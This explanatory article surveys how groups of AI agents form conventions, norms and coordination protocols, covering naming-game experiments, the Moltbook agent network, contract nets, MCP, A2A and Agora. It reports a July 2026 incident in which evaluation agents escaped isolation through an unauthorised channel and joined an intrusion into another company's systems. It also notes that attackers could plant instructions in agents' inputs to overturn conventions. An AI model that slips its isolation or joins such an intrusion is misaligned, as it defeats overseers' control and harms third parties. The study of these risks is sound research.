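# Can groups of AI agents build their own institutions? Norms, coordination protocols and the ordering of legal, organisational and task rules

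## What are norms, protocols and institutions among AI agents, and which levels of rules apply to them?

An agent is a software system that pursues tasks by taking actions and exchanging messages. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Most recent agents are built around a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and generate more of it. Agents with different owners need common rules for much the same reasons people do. Two agents may compete for the same thing, and each depends on what the others do next. Designers usually write the rules beforehand, but agents can also develop their own. Someone then has to work out how those rules rank against the law and the owners' instructions.

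### An invented example: three hospitals and one scanner

In an invented example, three hospitals, A, B and C, share one scanner, and each has an agent that books slots on it. The law restricts the disclosure of health data. Hospital A requires its agent to log a reason for every urgent booking. All three agents have the task of filling every slot.

After a while the agents adopt a rule that nobody at any of the hospitals wrote: whoever asks for an urgent slot must state the patient's diagnosis on a shared board that all three agents can read. The rule helps with the task, since the agents can now compare urgent requests. It also goes well beyond Hospital A's requirement to keep an internal log, because it shares the diagnosis with the two other hospitals, and it may break the law.

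### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A software system that pursues tasks by taking actions and exchanging messages | The program that books scans for Hospital A |
| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts | Hospital A |
| Convention | A shared way of acting that each agent wants to follow as long as the others do | All three agents write times in the 24-hour format |
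| Norm | A shared standard that requires, forbids or permits an action, even where breaking it would pay | No agent may label a routine scan as urgent |
| Sanction | A cost or reward attached to breaking or keeping a norm | An agent that labels a routine scan as urgent loses its next turn |
| Coordination protocol | An agreed format and sequence of messages by which agents divide work or reach decisions | One agent proposes a slot, the other two accept or object, and the first confirms |
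| Institution | A lasting set of rules with roles, monitoring, sanctions and a procedure for changing the rules | A booking scheme with a coordinator, checks of the log, penalties and a monthly vote on the rules |

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) restates four properties that the older literature gives agents. An agent runs without direct human intervention (autonomy), responds in time to changes around it (reactivity), takes the initiative towards goals (pro-activeness) and interacts with other agents (social ability). Language-model agents do not have all four to the same degree. Bădică and colleagues report the criticism that developers often tune the models to answer a single user rather than to deal with other agents, which can leave them weak at tasks that depend on what another agent believes or intends.

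Simple rules can partly make up for that weakness. Boer and Sileno's chapter *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018, since revised to cover language-model agents) draws on the economist Ronald Heiner's argument that when a problem far exceeds an agent's competence, the agent does better over time by following simple rules than by trying to work out the best action each time. In a group, rules also make each member's behaviour predictable to the others.

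The line between a convention and a norm runs through temptation. An agent that switched to the 12-hour clock would only confuse its own bookings. An agent that labels a routine scan as urgent gets the scan sooner. Ostrom (1990), in a study of people who share fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals, put the second situation in symbols. Let C be a participant's return from complying with the rules at a given moment, B the return from breaking them, and S the sanction. Breaking often pays more at once, so compliance is the better choice only if somebody detects the breach and the sanction is large enough that

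C > B − S.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false "urgent" label is worth 10 to a hospital and an honest label is worth 6. If the others always notice a false label, any sanction above 4 is enough to deter it. If they notice only half the time, the sanction has to exceed 8, because the expected loss is half the sanction.

Scholars use the word "norm" in more than one way. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, note a usage in which breaking a norm brings a sanction and breaking a convention does not. Ostrom's school draws the line elsewhere. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, summarises its "grammar of institutions", in which a full rule has five parts. For Hospital A's rule they would be:

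- the actors it covers (Hospital A's booking agent);
- a "must", "may" or "must not" (must);
- an aim (log a reason);
- conditions (when booking an urgent slot);
- an "or else" (or the records office suspends the agent's access).

A statement without the "or else" is a norm, and one that also lacks the "must" is only a shared strategy. Disapproval from other members does not count as an "or else" in this grammar, because nobody has the job of imposing it. The broader usage in the table above, which covers statements with and without an "or else", suits groups of agents better because it is often unclear whether anybody has that job.

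A norm also differs from a physical barrier in that an agent can break it. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of a railway that puts a gate in front of the platform so that nobody can board without a ticket. A booking form that rejects urgent requests with an empty reason field would be a similar barrier at Hospital A, though the agent could still enter a meaningless reason.

Institutions have the most demanding definition in the table. Ostrom defines them as sets of working rules that determine who may decide, which actions are allowed, what procedures and information participants must use, and what each participant gets. Working rules are the ones people actually use, monitor and enforce. She calls something a rule only if most of those it affects know about it and expect others to watch for breaches.

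Ostrom insists on monitoring because a group of equals has no one in the position of an entrepreneur or a ruler. An entrepreneur makes a firm's rules and keeps the profit, and a ruler makes a state's rules and keeps the surplus taxes, so both have a reason to punish offenders. In a group of equals, somebody has to put effort into devising rules that benefit everyone, including those who did nothing. The members then have to commit to the rules before they are tempted to break them. That promise is not credible unless somebody monitors, which takes effort from the monitor and benefits everyone. Standard theory predicted that groups would fail at this, but Ostrom found that some had managed it and others had not. On this definition, the rule about the shared board is not yet an institution, because no one checks the diagnoses, nothing happens to an agent that leaves one out, and the agents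 have no procedure for amending the rule.

### Rules that regulate conduct and rules that create statuses

Everything so far concerns what agents must or must not do, but some rules create new kinds of fact. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, calls these constitutive rules and distinguishes them from regulative rules, which govern behaviour that exists anyway, such as "Drive on the right". Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain piece of paper counts as a twenty-dollar bill in the United States. Unlike a knife, which cuts because of its shape, the paper pays for things only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle calls this a status function, and the status carries rights, duties and authorisations.

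The ban on labelling routine scans as urgent regulates conduct. Another rule creates a status, by making any message that the coordinator tags as confirmed count as a booking on the shared board. Once a message counts as a booking, one hospital has a claim to the slot and the other two have a duty not to take it.

Keeping the two apart also separates permission from power. Andrighetto and colleagues borrow an example from legal theory in which a priest whose church forbids him to marry a particular couple may still have the power to do so. The marriage is valid, even though his superiors then punish him. Similarly, if Hospital A's agent books an urgent slot without logging a reason, it has acted without permission, but the booking may still stand. The scheme's designer has to decide whether breaking the logging rule cancels the booking or only brings a penalty.

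*Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) disputes that constitutive rules are a separate kind. It seeks to unify them with regulative rules and with the game theorist's notion of an equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing course alone. As Searle reports their argument, property in land can come down to a pair of strategies: use the plot if you occupied it first, and keep off it if the other player did. Each player does best to follow this pattern as long as the other does. Hindriks and Guala then summarise the pattern as the first occupant having a right to exclusive use. Searle objects that the two strategies contain no right, so the summary adds what needed explaining. He also denies that driving on the right is an institution in the sense that money and marriage are, since it creates no comparable rights and duties.

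The equilibrium account may be enough to predict what agents will do. Suppose the three booking agents always yield to whichever of them asked first. An observer who knows this can forecast every booking. But if B's agent one day takes a slot that C's agent had asked for earlier, the observer can't tell from the pattern alone whether B has wronged C or merely done something unusual. C has a breach to complain about only if an earlier request counts as a claim. Complaints and remedies therefore need Searle's second kind of rule, or something that serves the same function.

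Searle holds that rights and duties of this kind are, as far as anyone knows, unique to humans, though he is comparing humans with animals, not software. The scanner example does not depend on whether software can have them. If the hospitals accept the coordinator's tag as making a booking, the booking's status rests on people's acceptance, and the agents only trigger it. A status that agents had invented among themselves, without any person's acceptance, would be a much harder case for his theory.

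### Two ways of ranking rules

People speak of "levels" of rules in two senses. One ranks rules by whether they come from the law, an organisation or the task. The scanner example has a rule from each source, and people usually expect the law to prevail over the hospital's policy and the policy over the task rule. The sources are also connected. *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design* gives the example of the US public corporation, whose form is prescribed by corporate and tax law, while the US constitution limits what those laws may contain.

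The other ranking, Ostrom's, sorts rules by what they do. Operational rules govern day-to-day acts, such as who may draw water and when. Collective-choice rules govern how a group makes its operational rules. Constitutional-choice rules settle who may take part in that rule-making and how the group sets up its procedures. She found the same nested levels in small groups as in states, and *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* extends them to courtrooms, boardrooms, clubs and the family dinner table.

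Each source can contain rules of every function. The table applies both rankings to the scanner example, again with invented rules.

| | Law | Hospital A | The shared scanner task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Limits on disclosing health data | Log a reason for each urgent booking | Fill every slot; state the diagnosis on the board |
| Collective-choice | How a ministry issues health-data regulations | How the management committee approves booking policy | How the agents pass rules for the board |
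| Constitutional | Who may legislate | Who appoints the committee | Which agents have a say in passing rules |

The agents' rule about diagnoses and the health-data law are both in the top row. They have the same function, and one ranks above the other only because of their sources. Ostrom would class the rule in the bottom right corner as constitutional, although its authority covers only one scanner. An agent instructed that "constitutional rules come first" could put its own group's charter above a statute if it took "constitutional" in Ostrom's sense.

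Her vocabulary adds to the risk. Lawyers call a constitution higher law, while Ostrom calls constitutional rules "deeper", by analogy with layers of software, and places everyday rules on top. Groups change the rules at one level while treating those at the next deeper level as fixed. The deeper rules are usually harder to change, so members can form steady expectations. Her ranking is about this stability and was not meant to decide which of two conflicting rules an agent should obey.

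Ranking rules by source addresses that, but it shows which rule should prevail, not which one a group follows. Ostrom found that some working rules merely filled gaps in the formal law, while others gave people rights and duties contrary to it. The three booking agents could likewise go on posting diagnoses for months even if the law forbids it. Following the legal philosopher Herbert Hart, Andrighetto and colleagues include among the basic features of a normative system the ability to tell which norms belong to it, arrange them in a hierarchy, apply them to cases and change them. Methods for stating such a hierarchy exactly are a separate subject.

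### From designed to emergent institutions

Institutions for agents range from those a designer writes in full to those that nobody wrote. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes one near the designed end, a proposed scheme for scientific journals in which the operators of research agents earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submitting papers. Törnberg's example from the other end is a July 2026 incident in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over it. They developed shared conventions and divided the work among themselves, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Törnberg mentions no settled sanctions and no procedure for changing rules, so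 this coordination falls short of an institution on the definition above.

Andrighetto and colleagues similarly distinguish norms that an authority creates for a group from norms that grow out of members' mutual beliefs about how to handle a situation. This leaves out a case that matters for agents, in which the members of a group deliberately write their own rules. Ostrom's water users did this, sometimes in settings as informal as the local coffeehouse. A law that agents draft and vote on is emergent because it arises from their interaction and no designer wrote it in advance, but it can be as explicit as a statute.

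In a mixed arrangement, the hospitals could decide which agents vote and by what majority, and let the agents set the operational rules. Researchers have begun to run experiments with such arrangements. Törnberg favours a similar division, in which humans keep authority over the group's purposes and the risks it may take, and agents choose their means within those limits. He also expects formal rules and actual practice to diverge, as they do in human organisations, so even a fully designed scheme would soon be partly shaped by the agents' own practice.

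### Research before language models

Computer scientists were working on these questions well before language models could hold a conversation. From the early 1990s they built agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. They then gave agents obligations, permissions and roles, in some cases inside "electronic institutions", software environments described in terms taken from human institutions. Researchers in this field, called normative multi-agent systems, held seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, in 2007, 2009 and 2012. The last brought together about forty specialists and led to the volume by Andrighetto and colleagues. The field's formal tools worked better for simulating societies than for running practical systems, and Boer and Sileno find that current language-model agents reflect surprisingly little of its work.

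The older work needs some changes before it applies to language-model agents. Programmers of the earlier agents wrote beliefs and plans in symbols that anyone could inspect, and the agent kept a new fact until something revised it. A language model has no such store. Bădică and colleagues explain that a fact in the prompt affects the current session but does not change the model, while retraining the model to add the fact is slow and costly. The same must hold for a rule. If the booking agents agree on Monday to state diagnoses on the board, the agreement will still guide them on Tuesday only if each agent's input includes a record of it, kept in an agent's memory or on the board. An older design partly solves this problem. Engineers gave agents shared objects, such as a common calendar or blackboard, that kept their state over time and could enforce rules on whoever used them.

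## Do AI agents develop shared norms without being told to?

Language models don't retain agreements by themselves, so researchers studying how agents form conventions usually give each agent some memory of its past interactions. The naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise, gives agents this memory in a very simple setting. Theorists studied it in computer simulations, and experimenters later ran it with human volunteers.

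### How the naming game works

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, played the game with groups of language-model agents (LLM is short for large language model). It runs as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random from the group.
2. Each agent receives a list of permitted names, usually single letters, and picks one without seeing the other's choice.
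3. If the two names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory records the two choices and the payoff. It holds the last five interactions, so the oldest one eventually drops out.
5. The program picks another pair and repeats the procedure.

The prompt contains the rules, the agent's memory and score, and the aim of collecting as many points as possible given what the other player does. It describes a game of 100 rounds against a single "Player 2", although the partner keeps changing, and it doesn't mention a group. The agents know that a match earns points, but nobody gives them a name to agree on or any reward for agreement across the group.

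A small hypothetical example shows how a convention can still spread. Suppose four agents choose between the names Q and M. Each agent picks the name that appears most often in its memory, counting both its own choices and its partners', and copies its latest partner's choice if there is a tie.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q (meets 2, match) | Q (meets 3, no match) | Q |
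| 2 | Q (meets 1, match) | Q (meets 4, match) | Q |
| 3 | Q (meets 4, no match) | M (meets 1, no match) | Q |
| 4 | M (meets 3, no match) | Q (meets 2, match) | Q |

After their mismatch in round 1, agents 3 and 4 swap names, which brings the group no closer to agreement. In round 2, agent 1 stays with Q because it has an earlier match on Q in its memory, while agent 3 has no such match and switches to Q. From round 3 on, every pair matches and the agents' memories fill with Q, even though no agent has met all three of the others by then.

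Real models followed their latest partner more readily than this rule does. With two names available, agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 kept the name they had chosen after a first match 99.4% of the time and changed it after a first mismatch 97.3% of the time. Even after a match followed by a mismatch, they usually switched to the partner's name.

### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran most of their trials with groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters, with a single model per group. They tested three Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first, few pairs of agents chose the same letter and several letters were about equally popular, but then one became dominant. With every model except Llama 2, the oldest, the group had agreed on a letter by population round 15 (a population round is a unit of time that scales with the number of agents). Further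 trials with Llama 3 reached consensus in groups of up to 200 agents and with all 26 letters on offer. The larger groups needed about the same number of population rounds.

The models might have seen descriptions of such games in their training data. To reduce that risk, the researchers rewrote the prompt in two other styles and replaced the letters with random six-character strings. Groups still converged. The models also answered most test questions about the rules and the history correctly, although some agents accepted a loss to hurt the other player, whom the prompt called a partner and not an opponent.

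The letters were interchangeable, but groups settled on some more often than others. This is partly because individual agents already prefer certain letters. When offered the whole alphabet, they mostly start with "A", and the group settles on "A". But groups also favoured one letter when individual agents had no measurable preference. Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M over Q in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M.

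The cause is how the model responds to its history. An agent that had failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history, Q against M and then M against Q, chose Q only 45.1% of the time, though an unbiased model would have produced equal rates. Asymmetries like this brought the share of M to 56.3% by an agent's third choice. Each later agent was then more likely to meet a partner who played M, to match on M and to keep playing it.

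The effect varies. Claude groups split 26 to 14 in favour of M, and 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Llama 3 groups chose M over Q in all 40 runs but F over J in only 24 of 40. Testing agents one at a time would not have predicted either outcome.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, testing four models on eleven pairs of socially loaded words. Because running thousands of agents directly would have cost too much, they recorded how likely a model was to pick each word in every possible state of its memory, then simulated large groups from those probabilities. An agent that remembers up to five interactions has 1,365 possible memory states. The simulations agreed closely with direct runs.

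Interaction between agents could strengthen, create or reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same starting tendencies, but groups converged on "her" for two models and on "his" for the other two. Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean only this gap between individual preference and group outcome, not a conflict with human values.

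Group size mattered because an early coincidence can decide the result among three agents, while among a thousand, coincidences average out and the model's built-in asymmetry determines the result. Groups of GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in about 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few combinations, such as large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young", never settled. A developer who tests ten agents and then deploys ten thousand may therefore get a convention that looked unlikely in the test.

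### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

If a share p of the other agents use Q, choosing Q earns 100p − 50(1 − p) points on average and choosing M earns 100(1 − p) − 50p, so Q earns more when p is above one half. An agent that knew the whole group's habits would therefore have reason to keep choosing Q as long as most of the others did. But an agent in the experiment sees only its last five interactions, so a few partners in a row who choose M can make up most of its memory.

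Flint Ashery and colleagues looked for the smallest number of committed agents that could make a whole group switch from one name to a rival name. They filled every other agent's memory with the first name, then added the committed agents, which used the rival name every time regardless of their history.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
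| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Experiments with people put the tipping point at about 25%. The tipping points for the models vary widely around that figure, and the name matters as much as the size of the minority. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs, with a memory of three interactions, so the estimated differences between models are rough. Still, in some groups, an outsider who controlled a handful of agents could change a convention that all the others had settled on. Flint Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers might do this by planting instructions in agents' inputs.

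### Groups of a thousand agents

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (final version published in *Science Advances*, August 2026), removed the points and the memory. Half the agents start with one meaningless option and half with another. A program picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of all the others with their current options, and asks which option it wants to support. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to agree, although the standard wording describes the others as "all your friends". Replacing "friends" with "people" and rewording the request in other ways made little difference to the most capable models.

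Let m be the share of agents that hold the first option minus the share that hold the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. With β = 0 every choice is a coin toss. Suppose the group stands at 60 to 40, so that m = 0.2. With β = 1 an agent joins the majority just under 60% of the time, and the majority doesn't grow. With β = 3.75, a value that fits the speed at which groups of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed, it joins about 82% of the time, and the majority soon takes over. Physicists use the same equation for atoms in a magnet that line up with one another.

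A growing majority may still fall short of unanimity, because agents occasionally make stray choices. When all the others agree, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents then has about N × e^(−2β) strays, and this number falls below one only if

β > ½ ln N.

For 1,000 agents the threshold is about 3.5. Most models' majority force also weakens as the list of agents gets longer, so each model has a critical group size beyond which full agreement becomes extremely unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In one simulation, 150 Llama agents had to split each time they failed to agree, and they kept splitting until the groups were small enough to stay together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group size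 tested.

The evidence at the top of that range is thin. The researchers timed GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents in a single run, and they based the claim about Claude on its measured majority force. They also report that the critical size rises exponentially with a model's score on a general-knowledge test, but that curve comes from a handful of models released in 2023 and 2024, excluding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is weak evidence about newer models. They compare the results with the roughly 200 people who can maintain an informal group. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, urges caution about that comparison because people coordinate through relationships, language and shared goals, whereas these agents only saw a list of choices.

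In the naming game, a larger group makes the outcome more certain, but in De Marzo's study it can prevent agreement altogether. To explain the difference, Flint and colleagues point to what the agents see. Their agents meet one partner at a time, while De Marzo's read the state of the entire group. In a real system, whether agents communicate privately or through a shared board may affect whether a convention forms at all.

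The pattern also depended on giving the options meaningless names, such as "k" and "z", and real rules are seldom that neutral. When De Marzo and colleagues named the options "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" strongly enough to break the pattern, and agents did not reliably join even a unanimous group.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents write posts, comment, vote and form communities, while people are meant only to watch. Researchers can observe agents there outside a laboratory game, though without experimental controls.

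For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected the activity of about 148,000 agents over roughly a month from late January 2026. In the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, they grouped similar posts with software, then asked a language model whether the ten most typical posts in each group showed a clear norm. The model identified at least one norm in 130 communities (69%).

They checked the judge against a natural event. Agents had begun to post orders for a token-trading scheme in a fixed, machine-readable format, and these orders made up 57% of all posts in the data and 96% on one day in February. The judge's descriptions identified the groups of these posts almost perfectly. This shows that the judge can recognise a repeated format. But the format may be only a template, and its repetition doesn't show that agents expect one another to use it or object when one of them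 departs from it.

The reactions to the trading posts are better evidence. Outside the communities devoted to trading, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the scheme, 305 of which complained about it. Among the communities that discussed it, complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 that had received trading posts and in 30 of the 60 that had not. An agent that objects to conduct in another community appears to be applying a standard rather than just following its own habit.

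Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked at a smaller set of 14,490 agents that run on OpenClaw, software people use to run their own agents. About 18% of the posts contained instructions, and these drew a higher proportion of cautionary replies than other posts did. The study used a crude keyword method to classify posts and comments. A post counted as instructive if it included a word such as "use", "run" or "should", and a comment counted as enforcing a norm if it included a term such as "unsafe" or "risky". A comment explaining that a command was not risky could therefore count as a warning.

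Two other explanations could account for much of this. One is that people directed what the agents posted. Ruan (2026) notes in *Governance by Design* that individual users and organisations deploy OpenClaw agents independently, and a person who deploys an agent can also tell it what to post. People hoping to collect tokens could easily have produced the many trading posts, and annoyed owners could have prompted some of the complaints. Manik and Wang assume that autonomous agents wrote everything in their data, but they did not test this.

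There is weak evidence that owners do not closely control what their agents post. Feng and colleagues compared agents' posts with the interests stated in their profiles, and only 5.8% of posts passed a similarity threshold that 5% of random pairings would pass. The evidence is weak because profiles are public, and an owner's private instructions may differ from them.

The other explanation is that the agents are imitating human text. Language models learn from many forum threads in which people follow a community's template and complain about spam, so a model placed in something that looks like a forum may do the same. The warnings that Manik and Wang counted may likewise come from training that teaches models to caution users about risky commands, which they would also do in a private chat. This explanation is more plausible because agents on Moltbook rarely answered one another, which gave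 them little chance to work out norms together. About two thirds of posts got no comment, and only 2.9% of pairs of agents commented on each other.

To separate these causes, a researcher could give the same agents the same instructions, hide their posts from one another, and see how many of the patterns remain. The naming-game experiments include a version of this comparison by measuring each agent's preference before its first interaction. Counts of posts on a live platform can't replace this comparison. Imitation less easily explains the complaints about the trading scheme, which was specific to Moltbook, although people have complained about repetitive posts for as long as online forums have existed.

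Ruan is more skeptical and finds no normative grounding at all in the OpenClaw ecosystem. He is looking for institutions that define and pass on values, and complaints alone would not meet that standard. He also cites a study by Yee and Sharma in which only about 12% of the 770,000 registered agents were active and 6.7% of attempts at cooperative tasks succeeded.

### From conventions to norms

Even if every convention in these studies is genuine, that doesn't mean agents will develop norms against profitable conduct. Once a group in the naming game has settled on Q, an agent that plays M loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, and nobody has to notice, judge or punish the deviation. This loss becomes more likely as more agents use Q.

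By contrast, an agent gains by falsely labelling its bookings "urgent" on the hospitals' scanner. The gain may even be larger when most agents are honest, because an urgent label stands out more when few bookings carry one. If agents respond only to payoffs, honest labelling will decay unless someone spends resources on monitoring and sanctions.

Flint Ashery and colleagues contrast their naming game with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, even though both would gain from cooperating. They leave more complex social norms to later research. De Marzo told Öz that his group's results show that agents have a basic ingredient for working together on complex tasks, but not that they can already do so.

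Conventions could still help a norm to form. The hospitals' agents can't object to a false "urgent" label until they agree on what "urgent" means, and they might reach that agreement through the kind of coordination seen in the naming game. On Moltbook, Feng and colleagues found that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes. If votes influence behaviour in this way, withholding them could act as a mild sanction, though a complaint alone takes nothing away from the offender.

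A convention also does not have to serve a good end. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that safety research concentrates on individual models while deployed systems increasingly interact in groups. De Marzo told Öz that conformity alone can lead a group of individually well-behaved agents into a stable state that conflicts with the values each was meant to follow. The conventions and division of labour among the OpenAI agents in Törnberg's July 2026 example served unauthorised ends.

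The booking agents' practice of posting diagnoses could sustain itself in the same way. If the other agents skip any urgent request that lacks a diagnosis, because they can't compare it with other requests, each agent does best to keep posting diagnoses, regardless of what health data law requires.

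## How do agents agree on a way of coordinating?

In the naming game, a program paired the agents and told each one when to choose. Agents that share real work have to decide such things themselves, including who asks, who answers and when an offer becomes binding. A coordination protocol sets these rules in advance. People wrote most of the protocols in use, but language-model agents can also negotiate one and write it down for others to use.

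### The contract net protocol

The contract net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, works like a call for tenders. The agent that needs something done is the manager for that task, and the agent that wins the task is the contractor. The roles last only as long as the task, so an agent can manage one task while working as a contractor on another.

Suppose Hospital A has an urgent patient and the scanner has no free slots this afternoon. A's agent could ask the other two for help:

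| Step | Message | Resulting commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Announce | A asks for a slot before 15:00, with bids due by 13:00 | A will consider bids that arrive in time, but doesn't promise to accept one |
| Bid | B offers its 14:00 slot in return for A's 9:00 slot tomorrow; C offers 14:30 in return for two of A's slots | B and C will each honour their offer if A accepts it before it expires |
| Award | A accepts B's offer and declines C's | B must give up 14:00 and A must give up 9:00 tomorrow; C owes nothing |
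| Report | B confirms that it has moved its patient and released the slot | B has kept its promise, and A now has to release its own slot |

The bid is the hardest of these messages to define. While B's agent waits for A's decision, C's agent may announce a task, and B could offer it the same 14:00 slot. If A and C both accept, B has to break a promise. A designer can prevent this by making each bid reserve the slot until the bid expires, but then even unsuccessful bids block slots that other agents could have used. Alternatively, the designer can let bidders withdraw after an award, in which case A can't rely on the slot until B confirms. All three agents need to follow the same rule, or A will treat B's bid as a promise when B meant only to express interest.

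### What current standards specify

The contract net works only if agents can find one another and read one another's messages. Two open standards now address this requirement. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as a hospital's calendar, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents with one another. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, has hosted both since August 2026.

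The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated July 28, 2026, uses JSON-RPC as its basic message format (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2026). A JSON-RPC request is a short structured text that names a method, such as calling a tool, and supplies the inputs. It also has a reference number, which the reply repeats. Clients and servers using earlier versions of MCP began with a handshake and could then keep a session open. Each request now stands alone and includes the protocol version, the client's identity and the functions the client supports (Model Context Protocol, release notes, 2026). A client can first ask a server what it offers, but doesn't have to.

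If a server needs an answer partway through a request, such as whether the user really wants to cancel a booking, it returns the status "input required", and the client sends the original request again with the answer attached. A server that needs to keep track of something between requests can issue a reference, such as a reservation number, for the agent to send back. The maintainers found that this works better than a hidden session because the model can see the reference and pass it from one tool to another. For long jobs, an optional extension lets the client check on a task and update it.

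MCP is less strict about identity. Its list of changes only recommends that clients identify themselves on each request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Separate rules govern access. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that one deployment can involve a user, several clients and servers, and the authorisation servers that grant access, sometimes across different organisations. A client must now check which authorisation server issued a code before using it, and it can't reuse credentials from one authorisation server at another. These checks establish whether a client may open a hospital's calendar, but not who is responsible for what it does there.

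The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol reached version 1.0 in March 2026. It has four main kinds of object. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an Agent Card as identifying the agent and listing its abilities, its address and the login method it requires. A task is a unit of work, a message can contain text, data or links, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. An agent can publish its card at a standard address on its website, where other agents can find and read it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents collaborate without sharing their plans or the details of their tools.

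Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation for A2A defines the stages of a task. A task is "submitted" once the agent acknowledges it and "working" once the agent starts on it. It pauses when the agent needs more input, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* reference, clients can subscribe to updates until the task reaches one of those four end states.

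Neither standard defines a bid or an award. The hospitals' agents could run a contract net over A2A by writing "this is a bid" in a message, as long as all three interpret those words the same way.

### From conversation to written routine

Agents that lack a common format can still use ordinary language, but then a model has to read and write every message, which is slow and costs money. Fixed formats are cheap to process, but somebody has to design and program each one. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, proposed a system called Agora in which agents begin with conversation and write their own formats for requests that recur. On the scanner it would work like this:

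1. A's agent asks B's in plain English whether it has a free slot before three. A model on each side handles the exchange.
2. When similar requests keep coming, the two agents negotiate a protocol document, a plain text that lists the fields in each message and what they mean.
3. Software computes the document's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Later requests include the hash and an address for downloading the document.
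4. Each agent's model writes a routine, an ordinary computer program that handles messages in this format. The agents can now exchange requests without using a model.
5. If a routine fails or a request doesn't fit the format, the agents go back to plain English.

C's agent can download the same document and use it with A, even if the two have never exchanged a message.

Marro and colleagues tried this with two agents, one that managed bookings for guided tours and one that supplied weather forecasts. Negotiating the document and writing the routines cost 4.3 US cents. Each exchange in natural language cost 2 cents on average, so the routines paid for themselves by the third request.

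Agora's developers then built a network of 100 agents, in which 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 agents offering services such as taxis and hotel rooms. The requests cost $36.23 in natural language and $7.67 with Agora, a saving of 79%. The gap widened during the run as more agents switched to routines. The figures are the developers' own and reflect the models and prices of 2024. The savings also depend on repetition, and a few assistants sent a large share of the requests, which made reuse easier.

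Marro and colleagues call the network self-organising, although they gave the agents their specialities and set up the links between them by hand. The agents worked out how to communicate with the contacts they had been given. In one case, a restaurant agent asked a delivery agent for a driver, and the delivery agent consulted a traffic agent, although none of them knew the whole chain.

*Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes the design as a gradual move from open dialogue to fully specified exchanges. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), which compares Agora with MCP, A2A and another protocol, notes that agents store and retrieve the documents without a central authority. They can use a document's hash to confirm that they have the same text, but they may still interpret it differently. If the scanner document defines urgency as "a number from 1 to 5", A's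 routine may treat 1 as the most urgent and B's may treat it as the least.

### Notes that outlive their authors

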